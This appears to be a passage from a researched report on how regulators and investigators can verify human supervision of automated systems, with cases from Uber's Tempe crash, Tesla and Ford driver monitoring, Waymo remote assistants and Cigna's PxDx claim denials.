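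Without such a log, nobody can be sure whether Uber ever checked the Tempe operator. NTSB investigators found no evidence that it had, and her supervisor did not report viewing any video of her. However, a check that found nothing would have left no record. Suppose managers had checked one run in 20 at random. The chance of their missing all 73 of her runs on this route would then have been

0.95^73 ≈ 0.02, or 2%.

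Either managers checked much less often than that, or they checked her and recorded nothing. The first explanation is far more likely, because supervisors told the NTSB that they rarely reviewed the inward-facing video. Uber regularly reviewed video from the outward-facing cameras because it used that footage to develop the software.

Uber had also removed a simpler check about five months before the crash. Until then, a second employee had sat in the passenger seat to take notes on the system's behaviour, and could have seen the operator using a phone. Uber gave the note-taking to the operator, partly so that it could run more cars. It still encouraged operators to report colleagues who broke the rules, but an operator working alone had no colleague in the car to report them.

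Arizona's rules did not require Uber to show that its operators were paying attention. A 2015 executive order required only that someone inside or outside the car direct its movement if necessary. A second order, issued in March 2018, required companies testing cars with nobody inside to submit a statement that they met certain requirements, though the state had no process for verifying it. Uber always had an operator inside, so it submitted nothing. The state thus required less evidence from companies when an operator was present.

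### Changes after the crash

Uber stopped testing on public roads the next day. When it resumed in December 2018, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph, it again put two people in each car. It had also installed cameras to monitor the attention of the person in the driver's seat. If that person looked away from the road for several seconds, the system sounded a chime and sent a report to a supervisor, who examined the video. Uber limited time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift, with a break after two, and had each employee acknowledge the phone policy. It also kept Volvo's emergency braking on and removed the one-second delay.

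A signed phone policy adds little, because the Tempe operator had learned the rule in training. The new cameras are a much larger improvement because they monitor the whole drive, so Uber can calculate the number of alerts per hour driven, which it could not do with the old spot-checks. Supervisors could still ignore the reports, so an auditor would also want to know how many they opened and what they did next.

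The NTSB recommended that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle-safety regulator, require every developer testing on public roads to submit a safety self-assessment. It also asked NHTSA to evaluate whether each plan had appropriate safeguards, including "adequate monitoring of vehicle operator engagement". Submission was voluntary at the time, and only 16 developers had submitted an assessment, while 62 held permits to test in California. The recommendation would have given NHTSA a reason to question a plan like Uber's, but evaluating a plan mainly tests its design. A plan that included random video checks might well have passed, so NHTSA would also have had to ask for the log of checks to verify that they happened.

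California collects operating data, but they do not measure attention either. Developers there must report how often the operator or the system itself disengages automated control. The NTSB notes the criticism that a developer can lower this number by making its system less ready to hand over control. A low number of disengagements, like a low override rate, may also come from an inattentive operator.

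### Hands on the wheel

Many car owners now do a job similar to the Tempe operator's, but without the three weeks of training. Tesla's Autopilot, for example, can steer, accelerate and brake, but the driver must watch the road and intervene when necessary. Engineers class such systems as Level 2 on a scale from 0 (no automation) to 5 (full automation). The driver has no manager to review the video, so manufacturers have built checks on the driver into the car.

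The older method measures torque, the turning force on the steering wheel. A driver who holds the wheel usually pulls it slightly to one side, and the car warns the driver if it detects too little force for too long. Torque is only a proxy for supervision, since a driver can rest a hand on the wheel while reading a message, and a weight fixed to the rim can produce the same force.

Crash data show that the first of these weaknesses matters. NHTSA began investigating Autopilot in 2021 after Teslas using it had hit stationary emergency vehicles. The Long Tail Pipe's *Tesla Autopilot under US Dept of Transportation scrutiny* (2022) quotes the agency's early findings. In eleven crashes with detailed data, every car had detected the driver's hands on the wheel before impact, but no driver took evasive action between two and five seconds before it. In crashes with video, the emergency scene would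 have been visible for an average of eight seconds.

*Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) reports the agency's subsequent review of 956 crashes in which Autopilot was allegedly in use. In 211 of them, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or object in its path, and 14 people died in those crashes. For 109 crashes, NHTSA could estimate how long an attentive driver would have been able to see the hazard. It was visible for at least five seconds in 59 of these, including 19 in which it was visible for at least ten. The agency could tell how the driver had responded in 135 incidents, and in 82% of these the driver braked less than a second before impact or not at all. NHTSA concluded that these drivers had crashed "despite fulfilling" Tesla's criteria for driver engagement.

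These percentages describe only crashes. Drivers who looked up in time and braked are not among the 211, so nobody can use the figures to estimate how many Autopilot users are inattentive. The crash count is also incomplete, because Tesla generally receives automatic data only when a crash sets off an airbag or a similar device, and airbags deploy in 18% of the crashes that US police report. The analysis does show that the torque check could pass a driver who was not ready to act, and that this happened in all versions of Tesla's hardware.

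Checking for torque may also discourage drivers from staying involved. Autopilot resisted manual steering, and if the driver turned the wheel hard enough, its steering function switched off while the cruise control stayed on. NHTSA identified 111 crashes in which drivers seemed to have switched off the steering function by accident. A Tesla driver had to apply enough force for the monitor to detect, but not enough to switch off the steering function. Other manufacturers' systems that NHTSA tested suspended their steering assistance while the driver steered and then resumed it.

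### The Autopilot recall

On 12 December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars, nearly all it had sold in the United States. In its filing with NHTSA (recall 23V-838), Tesla said that Autopilot's controls might not be enough to stop drivers from misusing it, though it did not accept the agency's analysis. Tesla's remedy was a software update that made visual alerts more prominent, added checks when a driver switched on Autopilot or used it away from controlled-access highways, and suspended drivers who repeatedly failed to stay attentive.

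By January 2026, Tesla had updated 2,007,492 of the 2,031,220 cars, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). This 98.8% completion rate measures whether cars received the software, so a car counts as remedied even if its driver pays no more attention than before.

NHTSA had already begun to question the remedy in April 2024, when it opened the review described in *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024). It had identified 20 crashes in updated cars, and Tesla had told it that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and that drivers could easily reverse that part. The 20 crashes do not prove that the update failed, because there might have been more without it. To measure the effect, NHTSA would need to compare crashes per mile driven on Autopilot, or how long drivers looked away, before and after the update.

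The agency's own tests give more direct evidence about one part of the remedy. Testers obscured the cabin camera that monitors the driver in newer Teslas. PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024) reports that NHTSA then found no difference between the old and new software in when the warnings began. This resembles a planted test of the monitor, but it does not show how well the update works when the camera has a clear view.

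A software update can also weaken monitoring. NHTSA (2023) ordered Tesla to answer questions about a setting that might allow drivers to use Autopilot for extended periods without any prompt to apply torque. An inspector who had tested the same model a few months earlier would have learned little about a car with that setting.

### Eyes on the road

A camera can track attention more closely than a torque sensor can. It typically sits near the steering wheel or mirror and uses infrared light to record the driver's face at night. Software estimates the direction of the head and eyes and warns the driver after they have looked away from the road for a set time. This would detect a driver who holds the wheel while reading a phone, provided that the camera has a clear view of the eyes and the glance lasts long enough.

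Neither condition always holds. In September 2026, US Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi asked whether NHTSA had tested Tesla's safeguards with the camera obstructed or with drivers wearing sunglasses or hats. Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026) reports that his letter cited 43 videos, identified by NBC News, of people who appeared to be asleep at the wheel of moving Teslas. Like Uber's 18 violators, the 43 videos are a count with no total to compare it to, so they don't give a rate. But if the drivers were asleep with the system engaged, even one video would show that the monitor could fail for at least as long as the video lasted.

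Ford's BlueCruise lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain highways, so it depends heavily on its camera. In early 2024, cars using BlueCruise hit stationary vehicles in San Antonio and Philadelphia, and three people died. NTSB (2026) found no record that the drivers or the systems braked or steered just before the crashes. The Philadelphia driver was intoxicated and using a phone. The NTSB also found that the monitoring systems let glances away from the road go unnoticed (KVIA, 2026).

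The San Antonio driver was looking at the navigation system. According to *Ford BlueCruise Safety Issues 'Contributed' to Fatal Crashes*, the driver received two alerts to watch the road 30 seconds before the crash but did nothing to avoid it. A more sensitive camera would not necessarily have helped, because the car had already issued warnings. If a driver ignores warnings, the car needs to respond more forcefully, such as by slowing down or safely ending the hands-free mode.

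The United States has no federal performance standard for these monitors, though the NTSB has recommended that it adopt standards for Level 2 systems. In the EU, the General Safety Regulation of 2019 requires a distraction warning in new car models from July 2024 and in all new cars from 7 July 2026. The technical rules, which the European Commission adopted in 2023, require a warning when the driver looks down for more than 3.5 seconds at speeds above 50 km/h, or for more than six seconds at speeds between 20 and 50 km/h. UN Regulation No. 171, which has been in force since September 2024 and which the EU applies but the United States does not, requires systems that both steer and control speed to monitor the driver's hands and eyes. These systems must warn a driver who looks away for five seconds and escalate the warnings if the driver does not respond.

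The Tempe recordings can be used to test such limits. In nearly three minutes before the crash, the operator looked down 23 times. At least 16 of those glances would have triggered no warning under either rule, because they lasted less than three seconds. Her last glance began about six seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at roughly 70 km/h. A warning after 3.5 seconds would have come about 2.5 seconds before impact. The NTSB estimated that she needed to brake fully about two seconds before impact to stop in time, so she would have had about half a second to look up, understand the situation and press the pedal. A warning after five seconds would have come as she was already looking up.

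The limits might still have saved Herzberg, because the operator's earlier glances, one of which lasted 26.5 seconds, would have set off warnings long before the crash. An operator who hears a chime several times in half an hour may put the phone away, particularly if a supervisor receives a report of each one. A shorter time limit would catch more glances but would also interrupt drivers checking a mirror or the speedometer, and drivers who hear many needless warnings may learn to ignore them. No time limit can detect a driver who faces the road while thinking about something else.

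To protect drivers' privacy, the EU's General Safety Regulation prohibits distraction-warning systems from making their data available to third parties and requires the data to be deleted immediately after processing. An inspector can put a test driver in the car and check whether the warning comes on time, but cannot use the system's data to find out how often ordinary drivers look away or whether they respond to the warnings.

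## Remote supervisors of driverless vehicles

A driverless taxi has no one in the driver's seat for a camera to watch. The company that runs it employs remote staff who can help over a mobile connection. The evidence needed to prove supervision depends on their duties, which range from driving the car to answering an occasional question.

### Driving, assisting and monitoring

In remote driving, a person steers, brakes and accelerates from a desk. An investigator would want the same evidence as for a driver in the car, including where the person looked, plus a record of the video delay.

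In remote assistance, a person gives information or advice to the automated driving system, the software and sensors that control the vehicle, but the system does the driving. Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, limits its remote staff to this role. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, told a US senator that a truck requests help in unusual situations, such as an odd road closure, and follows the reply only if it can do so safely. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for the company's taxis. Waymo's assistants do not continuously monitor any car or group of cars. They wait in a pool for the next request, and an exchange usually lasts seconds.

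This kind of supervision can only mean giving a correct answer soon enough to be useful. The car's software also determines which moments are supervised, because a remote assistant sees only those when the software detects that it needs help. A car that mistakes a closed lane for an open one may send no request.

Continuous monitoring means that a person watches one or more vehicles and can step in without a request. This is closest to the everyday meaning of supervision, but it is hard to do well. The Uber operator in Tempe failed to do it with only one car to watch. Someone with 20 video feeds can give each one an average of three seconds a minute, so an auditor would need to know how many vehicles each person was watching as well as whether that person was paying attention.

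Some companies combine these jobs. Tesla's assistants in Austin, Texas, normally respond to requests, but Tesla told the same senator in its letter that they may take direct control as a last resort. They can take over only when the car is travelling at 2 mph or less, and can then drive it at up to 10 mph. Waymo has a tool that lets specially trained staff prompt a stopped car to move off a fast road at 2 mph, but says it has never used the tool outside training.

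### Germany's Technical Supervision

Germany amended its Road Traffic Act in 2021 to allow driverless vehicles in defined operating areas. The rules are in sections 1d to 1l, and a 2022 ordinance, the AFGBV, adds detail. Each vehicle must have a "Technical Supervision", which the Act defines as a natural person who can deactivate the vehicle while it is operating and approve certain manoeuvres.

The supervisor's duties begin with a signal from the vehicle. When a vehicle can continue only by breaking a traffic rule, for example by crossing a solid line to pass a broken-down lorry, it must put itself into a safe state, propose a manoeuvre and send the supervisor the data needed to judge it. The supervisor decides whether to approve the manoeuvre. The supervisor must also deactivate the autonomous function when the vehicle indicates a need, assess the vehicle's reports on its own condition,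 and contact any passengers after the vehicle has put itself into a safe state.

None of these duties requires anyone to watch the road continuously, so despite its name, the Technical Supervision is much closer to remote assistance than to monitoring. Germany regulates remote driving separately, under an ordinance in force since December 2025.

As issued in 2022, the AFGBV required supervisors to have an engineering degree or a technician's qualification in a relevant field, along with training and a driving licence. An inspector can check these credentials on paper. Neither the Act nor the ordinance limits how many vehicles one person may supervise.

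Section 1g requires the vehicle's keeper, usually the company that runs it, to store data including the vehicle's position, the times at which the autonomous function went on and off, the times of approved manoeuvres, any commands from outside the vehicle, and the delay and bandwidth of the connection. The Federal Motor Transport Authority can demand these data.

The authority could therefore learn from the listed data that somebody approved a manoeuvre at 14:03 over a working connection, but not how many other vehicles that person was responsible for or whether they examined the video before agreeing. It would learn less about a moment without an intervention. The Act lists the occasions for saving the data: interventions by the supervisor, accidents and near-accidents, unplanned lane changes or swerves, and disruptions to operation. A keeper who saves data only on those occasions would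 have none from an hour in which none of them occurred.

During that hour, German law requires little of the supervisor beyond being available. Availability is still worth checking, because a vehicle that needs approval will wait if the supervisor is asleep or busy with ten other vehicles. The authority would need control room records to check this, such as login times and the number of requests waiting.

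### Operators in the UK and Switzerland

Under the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a vehicle travels autonomously only if equipment controls it and no individual is monitoring it or its surroundings "with a view to immediate intervention". If a company's staff watched every car, ready to brake, its cars would not meet that definition.

The Act provides for licensed operators for journeys with nobody on board who is responsible for the vehicle. The operator is to have general responsibility for detecting problems during a journey and responding to them. This involves more than answering the car's requests for help, because a car that has misread a situation may not send one. Responding can also mean dealing with people outside the car. According to the NTSB, after a Waymo car hit and slightly injured a child in Santa Monica, California, in January 2026, a remote assistant called 911 and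 later gave the car directions to the kerb.

The Act leaves much of the detail to regulations, including what data operators must collect and share. Those regulations will determine whether a British regulator can check if a given car was supervised at a given moment. The Act does not require a time-stamped record of every alert and response, but the regulations could. The Act also makes it an offence to give false safety information or withhold it. The government says it aims to bring the full regime into force in the second half of 2027.

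Switzerland's approach is closer to the everyday idea of supervision. Since March 2025, it has allowed driverless vehicles on approved routes if an operator in a control centre monitors them. The vehicle must also carry a device that records its driving mode. This record can show that the automated system was driving at a given time, but not that the operator was looking at the screen. As in Germany, evidence about the operator would have to come from the control centre.

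### California's reports and notices

California adopted new autonomous vehicle rules on 28 April 2026. *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (California Department of Motor Vehicles [DMV], 2026) describes them as a comprehensive update. California State Assembly (2026) calls them the most significant change since the DMV first permitted driverless testing and deployment in 2018.

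The 2018 rules required companies testing without a driver to certify that they would continuously monitor the vehicle's status and its communication link. A computer can do most of this monitoring, since status includes location and faults. Used Car News' *State DMV Adopts Autonomous Vehicle Regs* reports that the 2026 rules add standards for remote operations personnel.

The 2026 rules also require companies to report more data. Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026), a law firm's summary, says these data include collisions, immobilised vehicles and system failures that affect the driving, depending on the permit. The DMV also collects miles driven. A report that a car blocked a junction might lead the DMV to ask whether remote help came late. But the DMV cannot learn from mileage who was available to help a car that finished its trip normally.

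The DMV can demand more, however, by sending a company a "Preliminary Information Notice" about traffic violations, risky behaviour or other issues. Since 1 July 2026, police officers who see an apparent violation have also been able to issue a notice of noncompliance, to which the company must respond within 72 hours. California could therefore probably reconstruct how a given car was supervised at a given moment if the company had kept its logs, but it would have little reason to ask unless something had already gone wrong.

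The DMV can also restrict a company because of what its cars do. In November 2026 it barred Waymo from California's freeways after the company's taxis entered active construction zones (The Straits Times, *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, 2026). Other people on the road can see a car in a construction zone, but they can't see whether an assistant was involved, as the company can.

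### Seven companies and 14 questions

In February 2026, Edward Markey, a Democratic senator from Massachusetts, tried to get some of this information by sending letters with 14 questions to each of seven companies: Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox (Markey, 2026). He asked how often vehicles called for help, per mile or per trip, and how often the human's input changed the vehicle's plan. He also asked about logging, staff qualifications, connection delays and the number of vehicles per assistant.

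*Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Markey, March 2026) reports that all seven companies refused to disclose how often their staff intervene. Aurora replied that the frequency "varies". May Mobility called its figure confidential and argued that figures from different companies would not be comparable. Tesla's letter skips the question, going from 1(b) to 1(d). Waymo said it keeps detailed figures by city and time of day to plan its staffing, but that the raw number of requests is "not material" to understanding how well its system performs.

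Motional instead reported the share of its remote interactions that involved help with unusual stationary obstacles. That share had fallen from about 90% in 2022 to about 6%. This suggests that its software got better at handling such obstacles, but without the total number of interactions, nobody outside the company can tell whether its cars need less help overall.

The companies were more open about delays and licences. The delays below are one-way, in milliseconds, as the Office of Senator Markey reports them.

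| Company | Average delay | Worst delay | Driving licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | not disclosed | not disclosed | US |
| May Mobility | 100–140 | 500 | US |
| Motional | 300 from the car, 80 to it | not reported | US, except a few staff with disabilities |
| Nuro | 200 | not reported | US |
| Tesla | not disclosed | not disclosed | US |
| Waymo | 150 from US centres, 250 from abroad | not reported | US staff: US; overseas staff: local |
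| Zoox | not reported | 333 | US |

Markey's office treats the range of delays as a serious risk, but its evidence is weak. It cites research suggesting that 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but acknowledges that no research has identified a dangerous delay for remote assistance. Waymo says that advice takes "a matter of seconds" on average to reach the car, including the assistant's review of the request. About half of Waymo's assistants work in the Philippines, and the extra tenth of a second to connect to them is a small part of that wait. Markey had asked how long a car waits before a human begins to deal with its request, which would have been more useful to know than the network delay.

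The replies on logging show that companies already hold much of the evidence that regulators lack. Aurora starts recording when a specialist opens the assistance software and links the session to that person's user ID. May Mobility records its assistants' screens throughout their shifts, though it does not keep the raw data from the vehicle after a session. Tesla logs every remote action and audits selected sessions each week. The assistants do not write these records themselves, so the records could help measure compliance. At present, each company decides which sessions to review and whether to disclose the results.

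In a letter asking NHTSA to investigate, Markey (2026) conceded that remote assistance is not inherently unsafe and may be an important safeguard. His office also announced that he was preparing a bill to set standards for delays and for assistants' qualifications and locations, and to require reporting (Office of Senator Markey, 2026).

### What 43 cars per assistant means

Waymo did publish one figure that outsiders can use. In February 2026 it had about 70 assistants on duty at any time and a fleet of about 3,000 cars, or roughly 43 cars per assistant. Assistants are not assigned particular cars, however, because requests go to whoever is free and has the right certification. Some of the cars will also be parked or charging at any given moment.

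The ratio can still set a limit on human attention. Seventy people on duty around the clock provide 11,760 hours of work a week, and Waymo's cars provide about 400,000 rides in that time. The average assistant time available per ride is

11,760 × 3,600 ÷ 400,000 ≈ 106 seconds,

assuming that the assistants do nothing else. Waymo's cars drive about ten miles for every ride, so nobody can be watching each journey from beginning to end. This supports the company's statement that its assistants do not continuously monitor the cars.

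The ratio of 43 cars per assistant does not show how often the cars ask for help. If an average request takes ten seconds of an assistant's time, assistants who spend half their shifts on requests handle about five per ride, while assistants who spend 5% of their shifts on requests handle about one for every two rides. The ratio would be 43 in both cases. A post on Human Progress treats the ratio as hard evidence that the cars handle the vast majority of driving situations without requesting human input. That may well be true, but the ratio alone cannot establish it.

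The same post says that China long required about one remote operator for every three vehicles but has since loosened the rule. A regulator can easily check such a rule by comparing the staff rota with the number of vehicles. But this checks only documented compliance, and even if the ratio was actually met, that would not show that the operators were looking at their screens.

Averages also don't show how long cars wait when many need help at once. If 300 cars sent requests at the same moment and each request took ten seconds to handle, 70 assistants would work through them in batches, and the last cars would wait 40 seconds before anyone looked at their requests. Waymo described a similar backlog after a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, when a surge of requests from cars at dark traffic lights delayed responses. A regulator would learn more from response times in the busiest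 hours than from the ratio of cars to assistants.

### Does it matter that assistants only advise?

All seven companies told Markey that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. They also said that remote assistants advise the vehicles and do not drive them, except that Tesla's can take control at low speed. If a car is safe with or without help, many requests for help do not necessarily mean that it is dangerous.

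Waymo gives several reasons to distrust a raw count of requests for remote assistance. Some requests concern trivial matters, such as whether the car is clean. Its cars also request context when they could confidently proceed without it, and they resolve the vast majority of requests before an assistant answers. A company that published a high count might look worse than a rival whose cars sent fewer requests but made more mistakes. Companies could also lower the count by making their cars send fewer requests, just as they can lower California's disengagement figures.

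These are good arguments against a single headline figure, but they do not justify withholding the data from regulators. Companies could report requests by type, the share that an assistant answered, and how long the answers took. If companies count different things, that is a reason to agree on definitions. Markey's letter includes an example of the confusion that arises without them. An anonymous former Waymo operator reportedly said in 2021 that he'd had to "disengage" the driving system around 30 times a day, while Waymo had reported only 21 disengagements in more than 600,000 miles in 2020. He and the company may have been counting different events, but the public cannot check this.

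Frequency also matters because even advice can cause harm if it is wrong and the car acts on it. The number of such cases is

answers given × share that are wrong × share of wrong answers the car accepts.

Suppose one of the assistants' answers in 1,000 is wrong and the car rejects half of the wrong ones. If assistants answered one question per ride, Waymo's cars would act on bad advice about 200 times a week. If they answered one question per 100 rides, the cars would do so about twice a week. The error rate is the same in both cases, so a regulator who knew only that rate could not tell which case applied.

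The claim that a car rejects bad advice needs its own evidence. Waymo says its cars are designed to reject unsafe path suggestions, and that it checks this with every software release. This safeguard is plausible for a path that leads towards a cyclist, because the sensors can detect the cyclist. It is less reassuring when a remote assistant answers a factual question. The car may have sent the question because its sensors and software could not settle it, and it would then have little to check the answer against.

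### The school bus in Austin

A case of this kind occurred in Austin on 12 January 2026, according to a preliminary account based partly on video in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). At about 7:55 a.m., a school bus had stopped on East Oltorf Street to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms extended. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for it. Three other vehicles then passed the bus.

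The Waymo car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another vehicle passed the bus before an assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car then set off and drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the vehicle behind did the same. Nobody crashed, but Texas law requires drivers to remain stopped in this situation.

The car had stopped correctly before anyone helped it, and it moved off after a human gave the wrong answer. It might have moved off anyway, and the NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause. But the company's defence that assistants only advise is weak here, because the car did what the advice implied.

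Markey's office asks whether the assistant held a US licence and whether a slow connection had given them outdated information. Neither seems a likely explanation. Waymo's policy of accepting foreign licences applies to its overseas staff, and this assistant worked in Michigan. The car was stationary, and the stop arms were still out when it drove off, so a delay of a fraction of a second should have made little difference. More useful evidence would include the picture the assistant saw, how long they looked at it, and how many requests they had handled that morning. The NTSB's preliminary account does not cover these.

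Waymo's own log of the exchange might not have looked suspicious, since the car sent a question, received an answer and continued. An outsider could tell that the answer was wrong because the bus had several external cameras, including ones that photograph vehicles that fail to stop, and these provided separate evidence of what the bus was doing. Waymo could look for this kind of error with planted tests that mix recorded scenes of school buses in with real requests, which would put no children at risk.

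Waymo had already recalled its software for a related fault. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes cars that stopped or slowed for a school bus and then set off again before the bus had turned off its signals. Waymo told NHTSA that it had updated all the affected cars by 17 November 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026). The Austin incident happened eight weeks later. A software update that makes a car wait for a bus will not prevent such an incident if a remote assistant can tell the car that the bus has no active signals.

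Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* (2026) reports that a Waymo car passed another Austin school bus on 25 March while children were loading. In November, NHTSA opened an inquiry covering 2,895 cars into whether the recall had worked. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that, according to NHTSA, most of the school-bus incidents it had identified took place after the update. The Austin school district had documented 19 violations, and public schools in Atlanta had recorded six. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

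These findings make the January error look less like a single lapse, but they do not show how many of the incidents involved an assistant. According to Bot Mutiny, the total number is marked confidential in NHTSA's filing, so "most" could mean a few dozen incidents or several hundred. The absence of citations also does not show that the cars now stop reliably, because a citation requires someone to record and report the violation.

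NHTSA intends to determine what caused the incidents after the update. For each incident, it will need to know whether the car requested help from a remote assistant, what the assistant saw and what they answered. If most of the cars moved off without requesting help, Waymo has to correct its software. If most got wrong answers from assistants, Waymo has to change how assistants see and judge a stopped bus, or stop its cars from acting on a single answer.

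## Doctors who sign insurers' claim denials

Doctors at Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers, spent only seconds on each refusal to pay that they signed, according to the company's internal records. The patients had already had their treatment, so these decisions were less urgent than those of Waymo's assistants, who answer within seconds because a car is waiting in the road.

Many US states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer refuses it on medical grounds, usually that the treatment was not "medically necessary". Regulators expect the insurer's doctor, called a medical director, to examine the patient's records, check the coverage policy and use professional judgement. In California, section 1367.01(e) of the Health and Safety Code allows only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, to deny a request for lack of medical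 necessity. The requirement covers only refusals, so software may approve a claim without a doctor. When software recommends a refusal, the review protects the patient only if the doctor might disagree with the recommendation.

### How PxDx worked

In March 2023, an investigation by the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum drew wide attention to Cigna's PxDx ("procedure to diagnosis") system. Cigna had listed tests and procedures, along with the conditions for which it considered each one appropriate. Software checked each claim's procedure and diagnosis against the list. Cigna automatically paid claims that matched, and the software sent the rest to a medical director for denial.

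Former employees told the reporters that the directors did not see patients' records and signed the denials electronically in batches. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," one former Cigna doctor said. According to the internal records, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022 and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total.

The system saved money partly because a full review could cost more than the claim. Former executives said that processing a denial in the usual way, with a nurse screening the claim before a medical director reviewed it, could cost a few hundred dollars. Cigna had therefore simply paid many small claims. In 2014 it considered adding a test for nerve damage to the list, and estimated that it would deny about 17,800 claims a year and save roughly $2.4 million. The saving per denial was

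$2,400,000 ÷ 17,800 ≈ $135.

At $200 each, the reviews would have cost about $3.6 million, more than the denials saved. Cigna added the test to the list, but the decision made financial sense only if doctors spent very little time on each denial. In Coglianese and Lazer's terms, a proper review would have brought Cigna a loss. If a regulator had enforced a full review of every denial, Cigna would probably have gone back to paying these claims.

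### Cigna's reply

Cigna told ProPublica that it was "incorrect" to say its doctors could reject claims without examining them. In a press release that July, Cigna (2023) described PxDx as a way to pay clinicians faster for a small number of relatively low-cost procedures.

Cigna says on its website that the process covers about 50 tests and procedures, such as vitamin D screening and chemical peels. By its account, software approves and pays 94% of these claims, and the denials make up less than 1% of all claims Cigna receives. Cigna says the review denies nobody care because it takes place after treatment, and that clinicians in its network should not bill patients for the refused amount. A clinician can appeal or resubmit the claim with an updated diagnosis code. Cigna also says that its medical directors have no incentive to deny claims, and that the savings go to its clients, such as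 employers, and the people they cover.

These figures are consistent with ProPublica's. If 300,000 denials were 6% of the claims that went through PxDx, the software handled about five million claims in two months. The 94% supports Cigna's claim that the system speeds up payment, but it covers decisions no doctor had to make, so it isn't evidence of how doctors handled the other 6%.

Cigna adds that PxDx only matches codes, without algorithms or artificial intelligence, and resembles the process used by Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans. RACmonitor's *ProPublica Report on Bulk Medical Claim Denials Misses the Mark* similarly points out that many insurers, including Medicare, restrict tests to particular diagnoses. This is a good argument for having a list of accepted diagnoses, but the dispute is about whether Cigna's medical directors reviewed every claim where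 the codes didn't match, as Cigna says they do.

Cigna described that review in more detail in *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing in which each side summarised its case. It said the directors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information submitted with the claim, and could then approve the denial. It called the figure of 1.2 seconds inaccurate but gave no alternative.

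A doctor might need only a few seconds to check two codes against a policy, but the software has already made that comparison, so repeating it adds little. By reading the patient's record, the doctor may find a reason for the test that the codes don't show.

Cigna refused to pay $350 for a vitamin D test for Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier vitamin D deficiency, although documenting one would ordinarily have required a test. An independent reviewer then read his medical record and found the test necessary, and Cigna paid. RACmonitor objects that the story omits the diagnosis codes his own doctor submitted, so readers cannot tell whether the software applied the list correctly. The objection is fair, and one case cannot establish an error rate. But even if the software made no mistake,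 the reviewer who read the record reached the opposite decision.

### The lawsuit against Cigna

Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. The main ruling so far is the US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). Three of the six plaintiffs could not challenge PxDx because Cigna had not used it on their insurance claims. The court also dismissed all six plaintiffs' claims for unpaid benefits because they had not identified terms in their health plans entitling them to the money.

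The court let two other claims proceed for some of the plaintiffs. One alleges that Cigna breached its duties under ERISA, the federal law on employee benefit plans, and the other that it broke California's unfair competition law. Cigna's policies promised that a medical director would decide whether care was medically necessary, and Cigna argued that its doctors did so by signing. The court rejected a reading of the policy that would let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". It also reasoned that doctors who spent an average of 1.2 seconds on a request could not even oversee the algorithm.

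At that stage the court had to assume that the plaintiffs' allegations were true, so it made no finding on whether the doctors took 1.2 seconds. In its formal answer, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm" but admitted using it to determine whether certain services were medically necessary. The admission does not establish who made the decisions, because Cigna says the process includes the doctor's review.

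By August 2026, Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages, and lawyers had begun questioning its witnesses under oath. In *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), the two sides asked the court to give the plaintiffs until 29 October to seek permission to represent a wider class of patients. The court had already scheduled the trial for 30 November 2027. A similar case against Cigna is under way in Connecticut, and the two sets of plaintiffs are sharing much of the evidence. Both sides will need to establish what Cigna's timing data measured, because timings that start when a doctor opens a batch may leave out earlier work.

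### What review time can establish

A review time is a proxy measure, but a very short average puts a firm limit on how much anyone could have read. Suppose that reading a patient's file takes at least a minute. The largest share of files the doctors could have read is then

1.2 ÷ 60 = 0.02, or 2%,

and only if they spent no time at all on the other 98%. At most 6,000 of the 300,000 denials could have followed a reading of the file. The average does not rule out that doctors read a few files with care.

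This conclusion does not depend entirely on the disputed timings. ProPublica reports that one medical director rejected 121,000 claims in the first two months of 2022. Two months of full-time work is about 340 hours, so even if this doctor did nothing else, the time available per claim was

340 × 3,600 ÷ 121,000 ≈ 10 seconds.

Even if Cigna proves that the 1.2-second figure is wrong, it will still have to explain how anyone could consider a patient's circumstances in ten seconds. Cigna might answer that the doctor did not need to consider them because the coverage policy settled the claim. Timing the reviews cannot resolve that dispute, which is about what the law requires of the doctor.

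A long review time doesn't prove that a doctor reviewed a claim, just as a nuclear operator's long visit to a room of gauges doesn't prove that the operator read them. If a doctor opens a batch of 50 claims, goes to lunch for an hour and then signs them all, the log will show an average of 72 seconds per claim, enough to meet a legal minimum of one minute. The insurer could also ensure that every review met the minimum by programming the software to keep the "submit" button inactive until the minute had passed.

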